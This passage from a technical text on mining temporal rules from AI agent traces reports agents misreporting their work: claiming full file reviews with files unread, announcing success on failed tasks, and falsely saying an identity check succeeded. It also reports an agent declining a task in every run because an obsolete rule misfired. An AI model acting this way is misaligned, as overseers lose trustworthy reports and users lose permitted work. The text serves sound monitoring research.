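A rule can also outlast the problem it was written for. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded 118 failures over about six weeks in a personal repository that three AI agents edited daily. He recreated the conditions of five of these failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the fix that followed each one. The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure did not recur even without the fix. For one of the three, the fix was a written rule to read the newest log entry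 before quoting a decision, and the agent did so in every run, with or without the rule.

In the fifth task, an old repository rule caused trouble by telling agents to put off inessential work when a deadline was close. The replays used old files, but the computer's clock showed the current date, so past deadlines looked imminent and the agent declined the task in all six runs. A rule with such a simple trigger can misfire whenever the agent's environment changes.

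The study used only three runs per condition, too few to establish that any failure has permanently disappeared. But developers can use its method to look for obsolete rules, by storing the task that led to each rule and rerunning it without the rule whenever the model changes. The study's 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Detecting rare failures takes many more runs, and a rule against a disastrous action may be worth keeping even if the action never recurs.

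The replays also compared written rules with checks in code. In the one failure that recurred on Sonnet 5.5, the agent added a new file and left outdated counts elsewhere in the documentation, which happened in all three runs without a check. When a program rejected the change and listed the wrong counts, the agent corrected them in both of the runs it completed. A written rule about estimating how long a job would take made no difference to the older Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated badly in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it. These samples are tiny, but the mechanism is clear enough. AgentGuard's rules are text in the agent's prompt, so the agent can ignore them. A program can block a forbidden step whatever the agent decides, if it can recognise the step.

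## Turning agent transcripts into sequences of events

A program can recognise a forbidden step only if the step has the same name every time it happens. Transcripts rarely provide one. One refund might appear as a call to pay £40 on order 1182 and another as a call to pay £15 on order 2067, and the agent may describe them to customers in different words. Software that compares text treats all of these as different steps. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "vocabulary gap" for this mismatch between raw traces and the symbols a learning algorithm needs.

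Rule-mining programs look for events, and orders of events, that many runs share. The shop's five events can form 25 different consecutive pairs, and the common ones would appear many times in a few hundred runs. With 1,000 distinct steps, a million pairs are possible, and most of the pairs that occur at all would occur only once. Shortening the transcripts doesn't solve this, because the result is still free text. *TraceSIR* (2026), for example, describes a tool that condenses long reasoning, code and tool outputs into text that a model can read.

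### One run at three levels of detail

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent for a refund and fails the identity check, but the agent pays anyway. The table shows three ways to convert this run into events.

| What happened | Sender only | Tool name | Tool and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieved the order | agent, tool | lookup | lookup_found |
| The agent checked the customer's date of birth, which didn't match | agent, tool | verify | verify_failed |
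| The agent paid £40 | agent, tool | refund | refund_paid |
| The agent told the customer that the identity check had succeeded, and closed the case | agent | close | close_claims_verified |

The sender column doesn't show what the agent did, so any run with three tool calls and a closing message would look the same. The tool names are more informative but misleading here, because the sequence lookup, verify, refund, close follows the rule that verification comes before a refund. Only the last column shows that the agent paid someone who had failed the check, and even that column omits the amount and whether the order belonged to this customer.

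More detail makes the vocabulary larger. Distinguishing three results for each of the five events would give 15 events and 225 possible pairs. A detail is worth including if somebody might want a rule about it, so the shop needs the result of "verify" but probably not the result of "lookup".

Cho and colleagues compared how well a sender-only vocabulary and a finer one predicted failure. The finer vocabulary did at least as well on 10 of 12 datasets. The AUC differed by 0.05 or more on only four datasets, where the sender-only vocabulary had three symbols or fewer. Three of those four were the τ²-bench customer-service sets, where the choice of tool matters a lot. But a vocabulary can predict failure fairly well and still be useless for writing rules, since nobody can express "verify before refund" in terms of senders.

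In the fourth dataset, a collection of phone tasks called GUI-Odyssey, the final event is either COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE, which is the outcome label. The predictions were perfect only because the sequences contained the answer, so the researchers left the dataset out of their main results on failure. A developer who includes an event such as "task_failed" will likewise get a rule that predicts failure perfectly but only repeats the label.

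### Reading events from recorded fields

The labeller that needs the least compute is an ordinary program that reads the fields where the agent's software records each step. Cho and colleagues use one that labels a message with the tool's name if the message contains a tool call. Otherwise, the program looks for an action tag, then for a command inside a code block. If it finds none of these, it combines the sender with the type of content, as in "assistant: text".

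Tool names work well as event names for customer service agents, whose tools each do one job. They work less well for coding agents, which may do nearly everything through a single tool that runs typed commands, so listing a folder and deleting it would be the same event. For one coding agent, Cho and colleagues therefore sorted the commands into groups such as search, navigate, edit, execute and submit. Adding the message types brought the vocabulary to 24 events.

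Common formats for these fields are emerging. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises software records, publishes *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Documentation from the monitoring company Honeycomb lists the operation names, which include "chat", "execute_tool" and "invoke_agent". A companion OpenTelemetry document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, has the status "Development", so names may change between versions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* lists several tools that record traces, including MLflow, Langfuse and OpenLLMetry, which builds on OpenTelemetry.

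Such a program gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. When it makes a mistake, the developer can correct the code and relabel every trace. However, it can't determine from a tool's name whether the agent promised a refund, asked for confirmation or misled the customer.

### Letting a language model propose the vocabulary

When the important steps are in free text, a language model can define the event labels. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model that reads all the recorded conversations, writes a shared list of activities, and uses it to label each turn. Replies that differ only in wording, which the paper calls "surface variants", get the same label, such as request_confirmation.

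ATLAS, the system from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, splits this work into three stages:

1. **Propose categories.** The model reads batches of steps from all the runs. It suggests a category for each action, and another for the response, which records how useful the response was and what it concerned.
2. **Merge synonyms.** Different batches produce different names for the same thing, so the model receives the full list and combines categories with similar meanings.
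3. **Label each step.** The model goes through one run at a time and gives every step a pair of categories from the merged list. If the output has the wrong format, the program asks again.

The pairs separate each attempt from its result, as the last column of the table does. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried ATLAS on a security-testing agent, running it 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable practice machines. They then learned state machines from the labelled runs. They recommend a powerful model for proposing categories but consider smaller ones good enough for labelling, which makes additional traces cheap to label.

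Mistakes do the most damage in the merging stage. Suppose the first stage proposes check_identity, verify_customer and confirm_request for the shop. The first two mean the same thing, but confirming what a customer wants doesn't establish who the customer is. If the model merges all three into "check", the failed run F2 becomes lookup, check, refund, close, and it appears to have followed the policy. The list of merges is short, so a person who knows the business can read all of it.

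The paper doesn't report how often the labels were correct. Asking the model again fixes malformed labels, but not well-formed labels that are wrong. The model is given the whole run when it labels each step, so a label may depend on what happened later. For example, it might label an identity check "inadequate" because the customer turned out to be a fraudster. A rule based on that label would look accurate on old traces but fail in a monitor, which has to label each step before the next one happens. To avoid this, the developer can give the model only the steps so far and withhold the outcome.

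### Propositions that need judgement

An event is a single name for a step, but several things can be true of a step at once. A refund can be over £100, go to a new bank account and follow a failed identity check. A *proposition* is a yes-or-no statement about one step, and a labeller can mark any number of propositions as true for the same step. Some propositions depend on earlier steps, so the labeller may need the history as well as the latest message.

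The proposition "the agent claimed success without evidence" is useful but difficult because it combines a question about language (what did the agent claim?) with a question about the record (did that happen?). Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) answered the two separately in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files. A program counted a file as touched if a tool's output contained at least one line that appears only in that file. Without seeing the transcript, a judge then decided what the agent had claimed from its final reply, any saved report, and the program's list of touched and untouched files.

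In 774 of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of those runs and failed to disclose the gap in another 27.5 percent. The test is lenient because it counts a file as read if the agent read even one line, so agents that skimmed every file don't count as overclaiming. Still, anyone can recheck the program's part of the verdict, and the judge has only a short text to interpret.

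Judges do much worse when they have to answer both questions from the transcript. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines customer-service runs in which the agent announced success but the database showed that the task had failed. None of the five judges distinguished these runs from real successes with an AUC above 0.65 under any instructions, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept a confident closing message as proof of success. The judges were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

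Simple text patterns worked well for the narrower task of identifying what the agent claimed in a failed run. Labels based on phrases in the closing message, such as "successfully" or "I cannot", matched human labels in 91.5 percent of 200 cases, compared with 83.5 percent for GPT-5. That sample overstates the patterns' accuracy because it excluded the fifth of failed runs that they couldn't classify. The combined label can also be wrong even when both of its parts are right. An agent might truthfully report a refund but fail the task because it didn't change an address.

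### Labelling steps and checking their order

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) makes the strongest case for dividing the work between a model and a program. It tests language models as labellers in three simulated settings: a delivery-planning problem called Trucks, a cooking game in TextWorld, and science experiments in ScienceWorld. The table shows how often four of the six models labelled individual propositions correctly.

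| Labeller | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

A larger model helped in TextWorld but made almost no difference in Trucks. The Trucks rules depend on facts such as which parts of a truck are free, and a labeller may not be able to tell this from the current action. If so, a better description of the situation would help more than a better model.

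The researchers' program, TRAC, uses the labels to check the rules by *progression*. After each step, it rewrites each rule as what the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, the shop's rule forbids a refund before verification. In P2, "lookup" leaves the rule unchanged and "verify" permanently satisfies it. In F3, the refund comes before verification, so TRAC reports a violation, which the later "verify" can't undo. In P4, neither event occurs, so the verdict after the last step is still "not violated or satisfied yet". Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are always correct if the labels are.

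Small models that only labelled steps for TRAC outperformed the largest models acting as judges, which read the whole log and the rules in English. Giving the judges the correct propositions for every step did not reliably help, which suggests that they struggled with the order of events more than with recognising them. The comparison may slightly favour TRAC, because the correct answers came from running TRAC's own program on perfect labels. That program restarts a rule after each violation. If a package may be loaded only once, it flags the second loading but treats the third as a fresh start, whereas a judge could reasonably flag both.

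A second set of experiments avoids that problem. The researchers generated traces of random observations, such as a red oval next to a deer, and asked models whether one observation came at some point after another. Smaller models began to fail when the two were about ten steps apart and did little better than guessing as the gap grew. The strongest models handled this simple pattern even at long distances, but their accuracy also fell on a branching pattern with 16 possible routes. Accuracy was lower with more rules or more facts per step. More precise wording, with or without a logical formula, did not reliably help.

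The models in these tests had no tools. A current model that could write and run a short checking program would probably avoid most of these mistakes, but then the program would be checking the order. It makes sense for a model to label the steps that need interpretation and for a program to do everything else.

### How labelling errors spread

Even a low labeling error rate can leave many traces with at least one wrong label. If each label is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, a trace with *n* labels has no errors with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1 percent error rate and 50 labels per trace, this probability is 0.99^50, or about 60.5 percent, so about 79 out of 200 traces would contain an error.

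| Error rate per label | Labels per trace | Traces without errors | Traces with an error, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 95.1% | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 60.5% | 79 |
| 2% | 50 | 36.4% | 127 |
| 1% | 250 | 8.1% | 184 |

The last row describes a trace with 50 steps and five propositions to label at each step. This is the row that matters for anyone planning to use the accuracy figures from Alamdari and colleagues, because those figures are for single propositions.

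Labelling errors are a serious problem for a method that requires a separating formula, one that is true of every failure and false of every pass. Suppose the labeller overlooks the "verify" step in P2. The trace becomes lookup, confirm, refund, close, which is identical to F2. Since P2 is a pass and F2 is a failure, no formula of any length can separate them.

If the faulty traces remain distinct, the method may instead return a bad rule. Suppose the labeller labels the "verify" step in P1 as "confirm", giving confirm, lookup, refund, close. The correct rule, that a run fails if it pays a refund without earlier verification, now flags a passing run. The method has to reject that rule, and might add an exception for runs that begin with "confirm". The new rule sorts all seven traces correctly, but it would fail to flag a run that begins with "confirm" and pays a refund without verifying the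 customer. Some methods for learning temporal formulas avoid this by tolerating a few misclassified traces.

Most of the 79 faulty traces would do less harm, because many errors affect events that the rule doesn't mention. Mistaking "lookup" for "confirm" has no effect on a rule about verification and refunds. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the labeller misses every identity check done by text message, the errors affect fewer traces but all distort the data in the same way. A miner could then produce a rule that attributes failures to customers' use of text messages, and even a method that tolerates random noise might accept it.

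Cho and colleagues learned state machines from clean traces, then replaced 10 percent of the events in new traces with random ones. The share of each trace that the machines could follow fell by an average of 20 percentage points across four datasets. They did not test consistent errors like the text-message error.

A developer can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of labels by hand. If 300 labels contain no mistakes, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. But a sample of 300 steps may include only a few refunds, so the most important events need separate samples. When a developer can identify an event from a tool call, as with refunds, it's better not to use a model to label it.

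### Parallel calls and retries

A log lists steps one after another even when they happened together. *AgentTrails* (2026) points out that neighbouring calls may be unrelated, and that a call may depend on a result from many steps earlier. Suppose the shop's agent requests "verify" and "refund" in the same message. The log may list "verify" first, and a program that reads the list would find no error, even though the agent requested the refund before it knew the result of the check.

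The developer can fix this by choosing when each event counts as happening. "Verify" should happen when a successful result comes back, and "refund" when the agent requests it. The run then breaks the rule whatever order the log lists the calls in. For calls with no natural order, the developer can treat the whole message as one step at which several propositions are true. Temporal logic allows this, but methods that expect a single event per step don't.

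Sequences that record only tool names can miscount retries. If a refund fails twice and then goes through, the tool names show three refunds, although the customer received one. Recording the results gives refund_failed, refund_failed, refund_paid, which separates the successful refund from the failed attempts. This sequence can still be wrong if the payment service issued a refund but its reply never arrived, so a rule against double refunds should use the service's own records.

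Collapsing repeated events into one shortens the trace without harming most rules about the order of events, but it can remove useful information. In Advani's second dataset, of tasks in everyday apps, repeated attempts to place an order were among the best signs that an agent would admit failure instead of claiming success. A developer could keep the repeats or replace them with a single event such as "refund_retried".

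### Interrupted runs and several agents

A run can stop because the agent finished, reached its step limit or crashed. If the trace doesn't record which, a rule such as "every refund is followed by close" will seem broken in any run that stopped just after a refund. A final event such as "ended_normally" or "hit_limit" removes the ambiguity. Its name should describe how the run stopped, not whether the task succeeded, or it will leak the outcome, as GUI-Odyssey's final event does. For an unfinished run, TRAC's "undecided" verdict is the accurate one.

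Dropping interrupted runs can bias the collection. Advani excluded 3,120 app runs in which the agent stopped without reporting a result, which was reasonable for a study of false claims. A developer who did the same while looking for all failure modes would lose most of the runs in which an agent got stuck.

When several agents work on a task, their records may be stored in different places. The coding tools that Smyth and colleagues tested store helper agents' work separately, so the researchers merged the records before measuring which files the agents had read. Otherwise, a main agent that had delegated its reading would seem to have read almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of its 100 runs, so the error would have been large.

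After merging, each event needs to show which agent acted, at least for rules about who may do what. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) describes a way to identify the agent automatically by grouping model calls that share the same standing instructions. Adding the agent's name to every event multiplies the vocabulary, so the developer should do it only where the distinction matters. The shop's verification rule probably doesn't need agent names, because a check by one agent can justify a refund by another. But the check and the refund must concern the same customer, so the developer has to split any log that covers several customers before applying the rule. Otherwise, verifying one customer will appear to authorise a refund to another.

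## Mining rules from fixed templates

Once every run is a sequence of events, a program can search for rules without a language model. The simplest method starts with a short list of *templates*, which are rule patterns with blanks for events, such as "B happens only after A". The program fills the blanks with every combination of events and counts how many runs obey each rule.

Software researchers have used this method for about twenty years. Perracotta, a tool from 2006, looks for pairs of events that alternate in program traces. Texada, from 2015, accepts any pattern the user can write in temporal logic and tries every way of filling it in. Both look for rules that hold in ordinary runs. If the runs are labelled as passing or failing, a developer can look for rules that hold in the passing runs but not in the failing ones.

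### Six templates

Many of today's templates go back to a survey by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*. They wanted to help engineers write requirements that software could check designs against, because even simple requirements were hard to express in temporal logic. For example, it takes a formula with five nested "until" clauses to say that a lift may reach a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there.

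The researchers collected 555 requirements and found that 511 (92 percent) fit one of eight patterns. Three patterns accounted for 80 percent. However, the researchers, their students and their collaborators had written 304 of the requirements. The survey also covers rules that people chose to write, and agents may fail in ways those rules don't cover.

The core templates of Declare, a language that describes a business process by its rules, came from this kind of catalogue. *Declarative Process Specifications* (Di Ciccio and Montali, 2022) gives the example of a university where applicants can enrol only after uploading their certificates. Declare allows any sequence of steps that breaks no rule, which suits agents because they can often reach the same goal by several routes.

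The table shows six templates filled in with events from the running example. The first four appear in the 1999 catalogue, and the last two come from Declare.

| Template | Rule for the shop's agent | Failures that break it | Passes that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "Verify" happens at least once | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Absence | "Refund" never happens | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Precedence | "Refund" happens only after "verify" | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
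| Response | "Refund" follows every "verify", at once or later | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Succession | Both the precedence and the response rule hold | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Coexistence | "Verify" and "refund" both happen, or neither does | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |

All three failures break the precedence rule, and all four passes obey it. The succession rule also catches every failure, but it wrongly flags P3, a pass in which the agent verified the customer and paid nothing.

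Checking these rules is fast because a program needs only the first and last position of each event in a trace. The precedence rule holds if there is no refund or if the first "verify" comes before the first "refund". F3 breaks this rule because the refund is at step 2 and the verification is at step 3. The program can read each trace once and then check thousands of rules from the stored positions.

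### Support, confidence and vacuous satisfaction

P1 and P2 obey the precedence rule because the agent verified the customer before issuing a refund. P3 and P4 obey it only because they contain no refund, which is called *vacuous satisfaction*. Vacuous cases can make useless rules look well supported. If the agent had a tool for deleting accounts and never used it, every run would obey the rule "delete only after lookup", or the same rule with any other event in place of "lookup".

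To exclude such cases, each template has an *activation*, the event that makes the rule relevant. For the verification rule, the activation is "refund". Di Ciccio and Montali use it to define two measures:

support = runs that activate and obey the rule / all runs

confidence = runs that activate and obey the rule / runs that activate it.

In the running example, five of the seven runs contain a refund, and two of those five obey the rule. The rule's support is therefore 2/7, or about 0.29, and its confidence is 2/5, or 0.40. Its confidence is 1 among passing runs and 0 among failing runs.

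Somebody has to choose the activation, because the logic doesn't determine it. Di Ciccio and Montali point out that "whenever A happens, B happens later" is equivalent to "either A never happens, or B happens at some point after which A never does", but the second version has no obvious trigger.

These measures count whole runs, so they don't show how often an agent broke a rule within a run. A run that breaks a rule at one out of ten opportunities counts the same as a run that breaks it at eight out of eight. Counting runs is fine for refunds, since one unverified payment is a failure. For a habit such as retrying a failed tool, counting each occurrence would be more informative.

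A minimum support threshold can eliminate important rules about rare events. If only 2 percent of runs include a refund, the verification rule can't have support above 0.02. *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection* (2026) selects rules with low support and high confidence because they can describe behaviour that is rare but legitimate. A developer looking for failures also has good reason to keep the threshold very low.

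### Ranking rules by how well they separate failures from passes

*Discriminative mining* ranks rules by how differently they apply to the two groups. Ranking rules by their confidence across all seven runs would put "close happens at least once" first because it is true of every run, but that rule doesn't help explain why runs fail.

*Detection of statistically significant differences between process variants through declarative rules* (Cecconi, Augusto and Di Ciccio, 2021) demonstrates this on hospital records of sepsis patients. A lactic acid test followed 83 percent of triage events for patients over 70, compared with 53 percent for patients under 35. The paper's tool sorts the rules by the size of this difference and prints them in English.

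The printed list is readable but repetitive. Its first twelve rules contain only three findings: older patients were more likely to be admitted to normal care, to receive intravenous antibiotics and to receive intravenous fluid. Each finding appears once by itself and three more times with a condition such as "if the patient goes through triage", which adds little because almost every patient does.

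Rule miners reduce repetition by dropping rules that other rules imply. When two rules score the same, Di Ciccio and Montali keep the stricter one, because they want to describe a process closely. Cecconi and colleagues usually keep the most general one, because it shows more precisely where the groups being compared differ.

In the running example, a stricter version of the precedence rule would require a new verification before each refund. The two versions classify all seven runs the same way because none has two refunds. Deciding which is right would take a run such as verify, refund, refund, close, or someone who knows the policy. The general rule is the better default for explaining failures because no trace supports the extra requirement.

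One rule rarely accounts for every failure. *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things* (2021) describes a search for a small set of rules such that every pass satisfies all of them and every failure violates at least one. The method assumes that the templates can express a suitable rule for every failure. Because it requires perfect separation of passes from failures, it is also sensitive to labelling errors.

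Norouzifar and van der Aalst (2025), in *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery*, use a method that tolerates exceptions:

1. A program records whether each trace satisfies, violates or vacuously satisfies each rule.
2. It trains many decision trees to predict the outcome from these records. Each path through a tree gives a combination of conditions, such as "satisfies rule 1 and violates rule 2".
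3. A regression gives each combination a weight and sets most weights to zero.
4. The program groups combinations that cover similar traces and keeps the one with the largest weight in each group.

They illustrate the idea with 300 on-time and 300 late orders from a warehouse, where staff pick the items, pack them and print a label. Picking came first in 200 of the on-time orders and in none of the late ones. The other 100 on-time orders followed sequences that were equally common among late orders, so no rule about the order of steps could distinguish them from the late ones.

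On three real datasets, the trained models classified 74, 83 and 95 percent of traces correctly. The 74 percent result is barely better than always guessing the most common class, which makes up 72 percent of that dataset. The 95 percent result comes from hospital billing records, where the rule with the largest weight was that a record ends with the event "NEW". This was true of 89 percent of the undesirable records and almost none of the desirable ones. But the researchers had defined a record as undesirable if it lasted less than a day, and "NEW" presumably marks a record's creation. A record in which nothing else happens will be short, so the rule mostly restates the label.

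The weights can also be misleading. In one dataset of loan applications, two rules that covered similar traces had weights with opposite signs. Norouzifar and van der Aalst recommend relying mainly on groups in which the important rules all have weights with the same sign.

### Rules that fit by chance

A program that tries thousands of rules will find some that separate the groups by chance. With 40 events, there are 40 × 39 ways to fill a template with two different events, so 20 such templates give 31,200 candidate rules. If none of them were related to failure, about 1,560 would still pass a test at the 5 percent level.

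Cecconi and colleagues test each rule by shuffling the traces between the two groups 1,000 times. They keep a rule if at most 1 percent of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one. Since they apply this limit to each rule separately, 31,200 useless rules would still produce about 312 false findings.

Even a rule that fits perfectly is weak evidence in a small sample. In the running example, there are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven runs failed, and only one matches the verification rule perfectly. If failures were assigned at random, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 35, or 2.9 percent. That would pass a single test at the 5 percent level, but even 20 templates and five events give 400 candidate rules, which makes a chance match among them more likely.

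The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5 percent limit by the number of candidates. For 31,200 candidates, the limit becomes 0.0000016. A rule that separates the groups perfectly can meet it with 11 independent failures and 11 independent passes, but a rule with exceptions needs more cases. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) explains that the correction is too strict when many patterns overlap, as template rules do.

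The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict because it controls the expected share of false findings among the accepted rules. The program sorts the *m* candidates by p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong by chance. It then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most

0.05 × *k* / *m*,

and accepts the first *k* rules. If *k* is 100, the limit is about 0.00016, a hundred times looser than Bonferroni's. This procedure can fail for some kinds of dependence between rules. *SubROC* (2025), which describes a search for groups of cases that a classifier handles unusually well or badly, uses a variant that works under any dependence. For 31,200 candidates, that variant is about eleven times as strict.

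Shuffling can also account for overlapping rules. The developer shuffles the pass and fail labels many times, records the best score that any rule achieves in each shuffle, and accepts only rules whose scores on the real labels beat 95 percent of those best scores. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024) warn in *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* that repeating a search on many shuffled datasets is impractical for complex patterns. Templates require much less computation because the program can store each rule's result on each trace and shuffle only the labels. Labels for cases from the same red-teaming seed should move together, and if a task has both passing and failing runs, the developer should shuffle labels only within that task.

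Another option is to test the rules on cases that were not used to mine them. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) describes using half of the data to propose rules and the other half to test them. If the first half produces 20 rules, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0025, which a perfect rule can meet with six failures and six passes. In early experiments for *DiSARM* (2026), a system that mines if-then rules, many of the top-ranked rules failed on held-out data, especially when the dataset was small.

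*Reducing False Discoveries in Statistically-Significant Regional-Colocation Mining* (2024) points out that splitting the data may leave too few examples of a rare pattern in each part. A developer with 30 failures would probably do better to shuffle the full set. With several hundred failures from many seeds, there are enough to hold some back, which is easier to explain than shuffling.

### Templates for a model's confidence

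Templates can also describe numbers that change over time. *Signal temporal logic* replaces events with statements such as "confidence stays above 0.7". Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) used it in *Confidence over Time* to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They tested three small open models on science questions, causal reasoning, mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks.

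The method splits an answer into steps. A step's confidence is the average probability the model assigned to its tokens (words or parts of words). The method starts with 14 templates, such as "confidence never falls below a threshold" and "confidence drops sharply at some step". A program fits the thresholds to separate right answers from wrong ones, then combines the templates into longer patterns.

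Each pattern gives an answer a score called *robustness*, which measures how far the answer is from breaking or satisfying the pattern. For "confidence is always at least 0.7", the score is the lowest confidence minus 0.7. An answer with step confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.85 scores −0.1, so it breaks the pattern. The program converts the scores into a probability that the answer is correct. In the full version, a small neural network also adjusts the thresholds for each question.

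The full version's AUC ranged from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. It beat the average confidence over the whole answer in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, but in eight of those the gain was at most 0.03. The two largest gains, about 0.11 each, were on BIG-Bench Hard. The timing of low confidence therefore usually adds only a little information.

Patterns for wrong answers were more alike across question sets than patterns for right answers. Their average overlap (Jaccard index) was between 0.74 and 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.55 for right answers. Some overlap is inevitable when all the patterns come from the same 14 templates.

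Mao and colleagues also tested whether patterns transfer by applying those from BIG-Bench Hard to the other three sets. The probabilities often became unreliable. For one model on science questions, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.5 percentage points with patterns mined from those questions. The gap was 17.6 points with BIG-Bench Hard patterns for wrong answers, and 50.6 points with BIG-Bench Hard patterns for both right and wrong answers.

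However, the borrowed patterns for wrong answers ranked answers nearly as well as patterns mined from the same question set. The two AUCs were within 0.02 of each other in all nine combinations, although in several neither did much better than chance. A developer could use borrowed patterns to decide which answers to read first but would need to refit them before trusting the probabilities. The method also requires token probabilities, which some model providers don't release.

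### How well templates fit agent traces

Tool calls are easy to put into templates. The forbidden pairs of tool calls that Sharma and colleagues extract from instructions match a Declare template that forbids one event immediately after another. *AgentLTL* (2026) presents a language for checking agents against similar rules, such as "every opened file must eventually be closed", and its rules can also refer to data such as file names. Programs also handle long lists of rules better than the judges that Alamdari and colleagues tested, since a program can check 31,200 rules as accurately as one.

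The main weakness of this approach is that a miner can't find a pattern outside its list of templates. *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames and its Implications* (2026) reports a test on artificial records of 16 variants of common process structures. Rules from the standard Declare templates were enough to identify nine variants, and additional templates raised this to 14. The records followed each structure exactly, so the variants would probably be harder to identify in real traces.

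Suppose the shop also allows a refund without an identity check if a manager approves it. The correct rule is then "refund only after verify or approve", which needs a template with three blanks. A miner whose templates have only two blanks might still report "refund only after verify", which would wrongly flag every refund that a manager approved without an identity check. Someone reviewing these false alarms could tell that the rule was wrong, but the alarms wouldn't identify the missing condition.

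The developer could give both events the shared name "authorise", or add a template for "C only after A or B". With 40 events, that one template adds 29,640 candidates. This almost doubles the original 31,200 and makes the corrections for chance stricter. Methods that build formulas freely don't need a fixed list of templates, but they have far more candidates to consider. Before adding templates, the developer should read the failures that no accepted rule covers, since these are most likely to show which pattern is missing.

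## Learning temporal-logic formulas from labelled traces

A formula learner builds rules by combining event names with a few operators instead of filling in templates. It tries the shortest combinations first and stops when it finds a rule that separates the failures from the passes. These rules are usually written in *linear temporal logic on finite traces* (LTLf), a version of temporal logic for runs that end.

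### Reading a formula

The simplest formula is a single event name, such as "refund". Longer formulas are built from shorter ones using the usual logical operators ("not", "and", "or" and "implies") and four temporal operators. In the table, A and B stand for any formulas, and every example is true of F1 (lookup, refund, close).

| Formula | True from a given step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X A ("next") | There is a next step, and A is true from it | X refund |
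| F A ("finally") | A is true from this step or from some later one | F close |
| G A ("globally") | A is true from this step and from every later one | G (not verify) |
| A U B ("until") | B is true from this step or a later one, and A is true from every step before that | lookup U refund |

A formula is true of a trace if it is true at the first step, so the formula "refund" alone is false of F1, which begins with a lookup. "A U B" also requires B to happen at some point, so "(not verify) U refund" is false of P4, which has no refund.

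The *size* of a formula is the number of event names and operators in it, counting repeats. "(not verify) U refund" has size 4. If a manager's approval can replace the identity check, the formula for a failure becomes "(not (verify or approve)) U refund", which has size 6. A learner that tries every formula up to size 6 will try this one without needing a template.

### The smallest formula that fits

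The learning problem is to find the smallest formula that is true of every failure and false of every pass. Negating this formula gives the rule that acceptable runs obey.

Finding a formula that separates failures from passes is trivial if the formula can be any size. Neider and Gavran (2018) point out in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* that a program can describe the first place where each failure differs from each pass and join the descriptions. This works whenever no trace is in both groups, but the result is little better than a list of the failures. The existence of a separating formula is therefore no evidence of a real pattern unless the formula is short, which is at least some evidence.

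Finding the smallest formula is NP-complete, even for restricted versions of the logic, according to *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025). A computer can check a proposed formula quickly, but no known method finds the smallest one quickly in every case. The number of candidates also grows very fast with the size limit. In experiments with only three propositions in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), a learner generated about 56,000 formulas at a size limit of 6, 3.9 million at 8, and 31 million at 9.

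In the running example, suppose the developer has every run except F2. The smallest separating formula is then "X refund", meaning that the second step is a refund. This is true of F1 and F3 and of none of the passes, but it is a bad rule because it misses F2 and would flag the run "verify, refund, close", which obeys the shop's policy.

Adding F2 rules it out. No formula of size 3 or less separates all seven runs, but three formulas of size 4 do.

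| Run | (not verify) U refund | X (confirm U refund) | lookup U (X refund) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: lookup, refund, close | True: no "verify" before the refund | True: refund at step 2 | True: refund right after step 1 |
| F2: lookup, confirm, refund, close | True: no "verify" before the refund | True: "confirm" at step 2, then the refund | True: "lookup" at step 1, refund right after step 2 |
| F3: lookup, refund, verify, close | True: "verify" comes after the refund | True: refund at step 2 | True: refund right after step 1 |
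| P1: verify, lookup, refund, close | False: "verify" at step 1 | False: "lookup" at step 2 | False: "verify" at step 1 |
| P2: lookup, verify, confirm, refund, close | False: "verify" at step 2 | False: "verify" at step 2 | False: "verify" at step 2 |
| P3: verify, lookup, close | False: no refund | False: no refund | False: no refund |
| P4: lookup, confirm, close | False: no refund | False: no refund | False: no refund |

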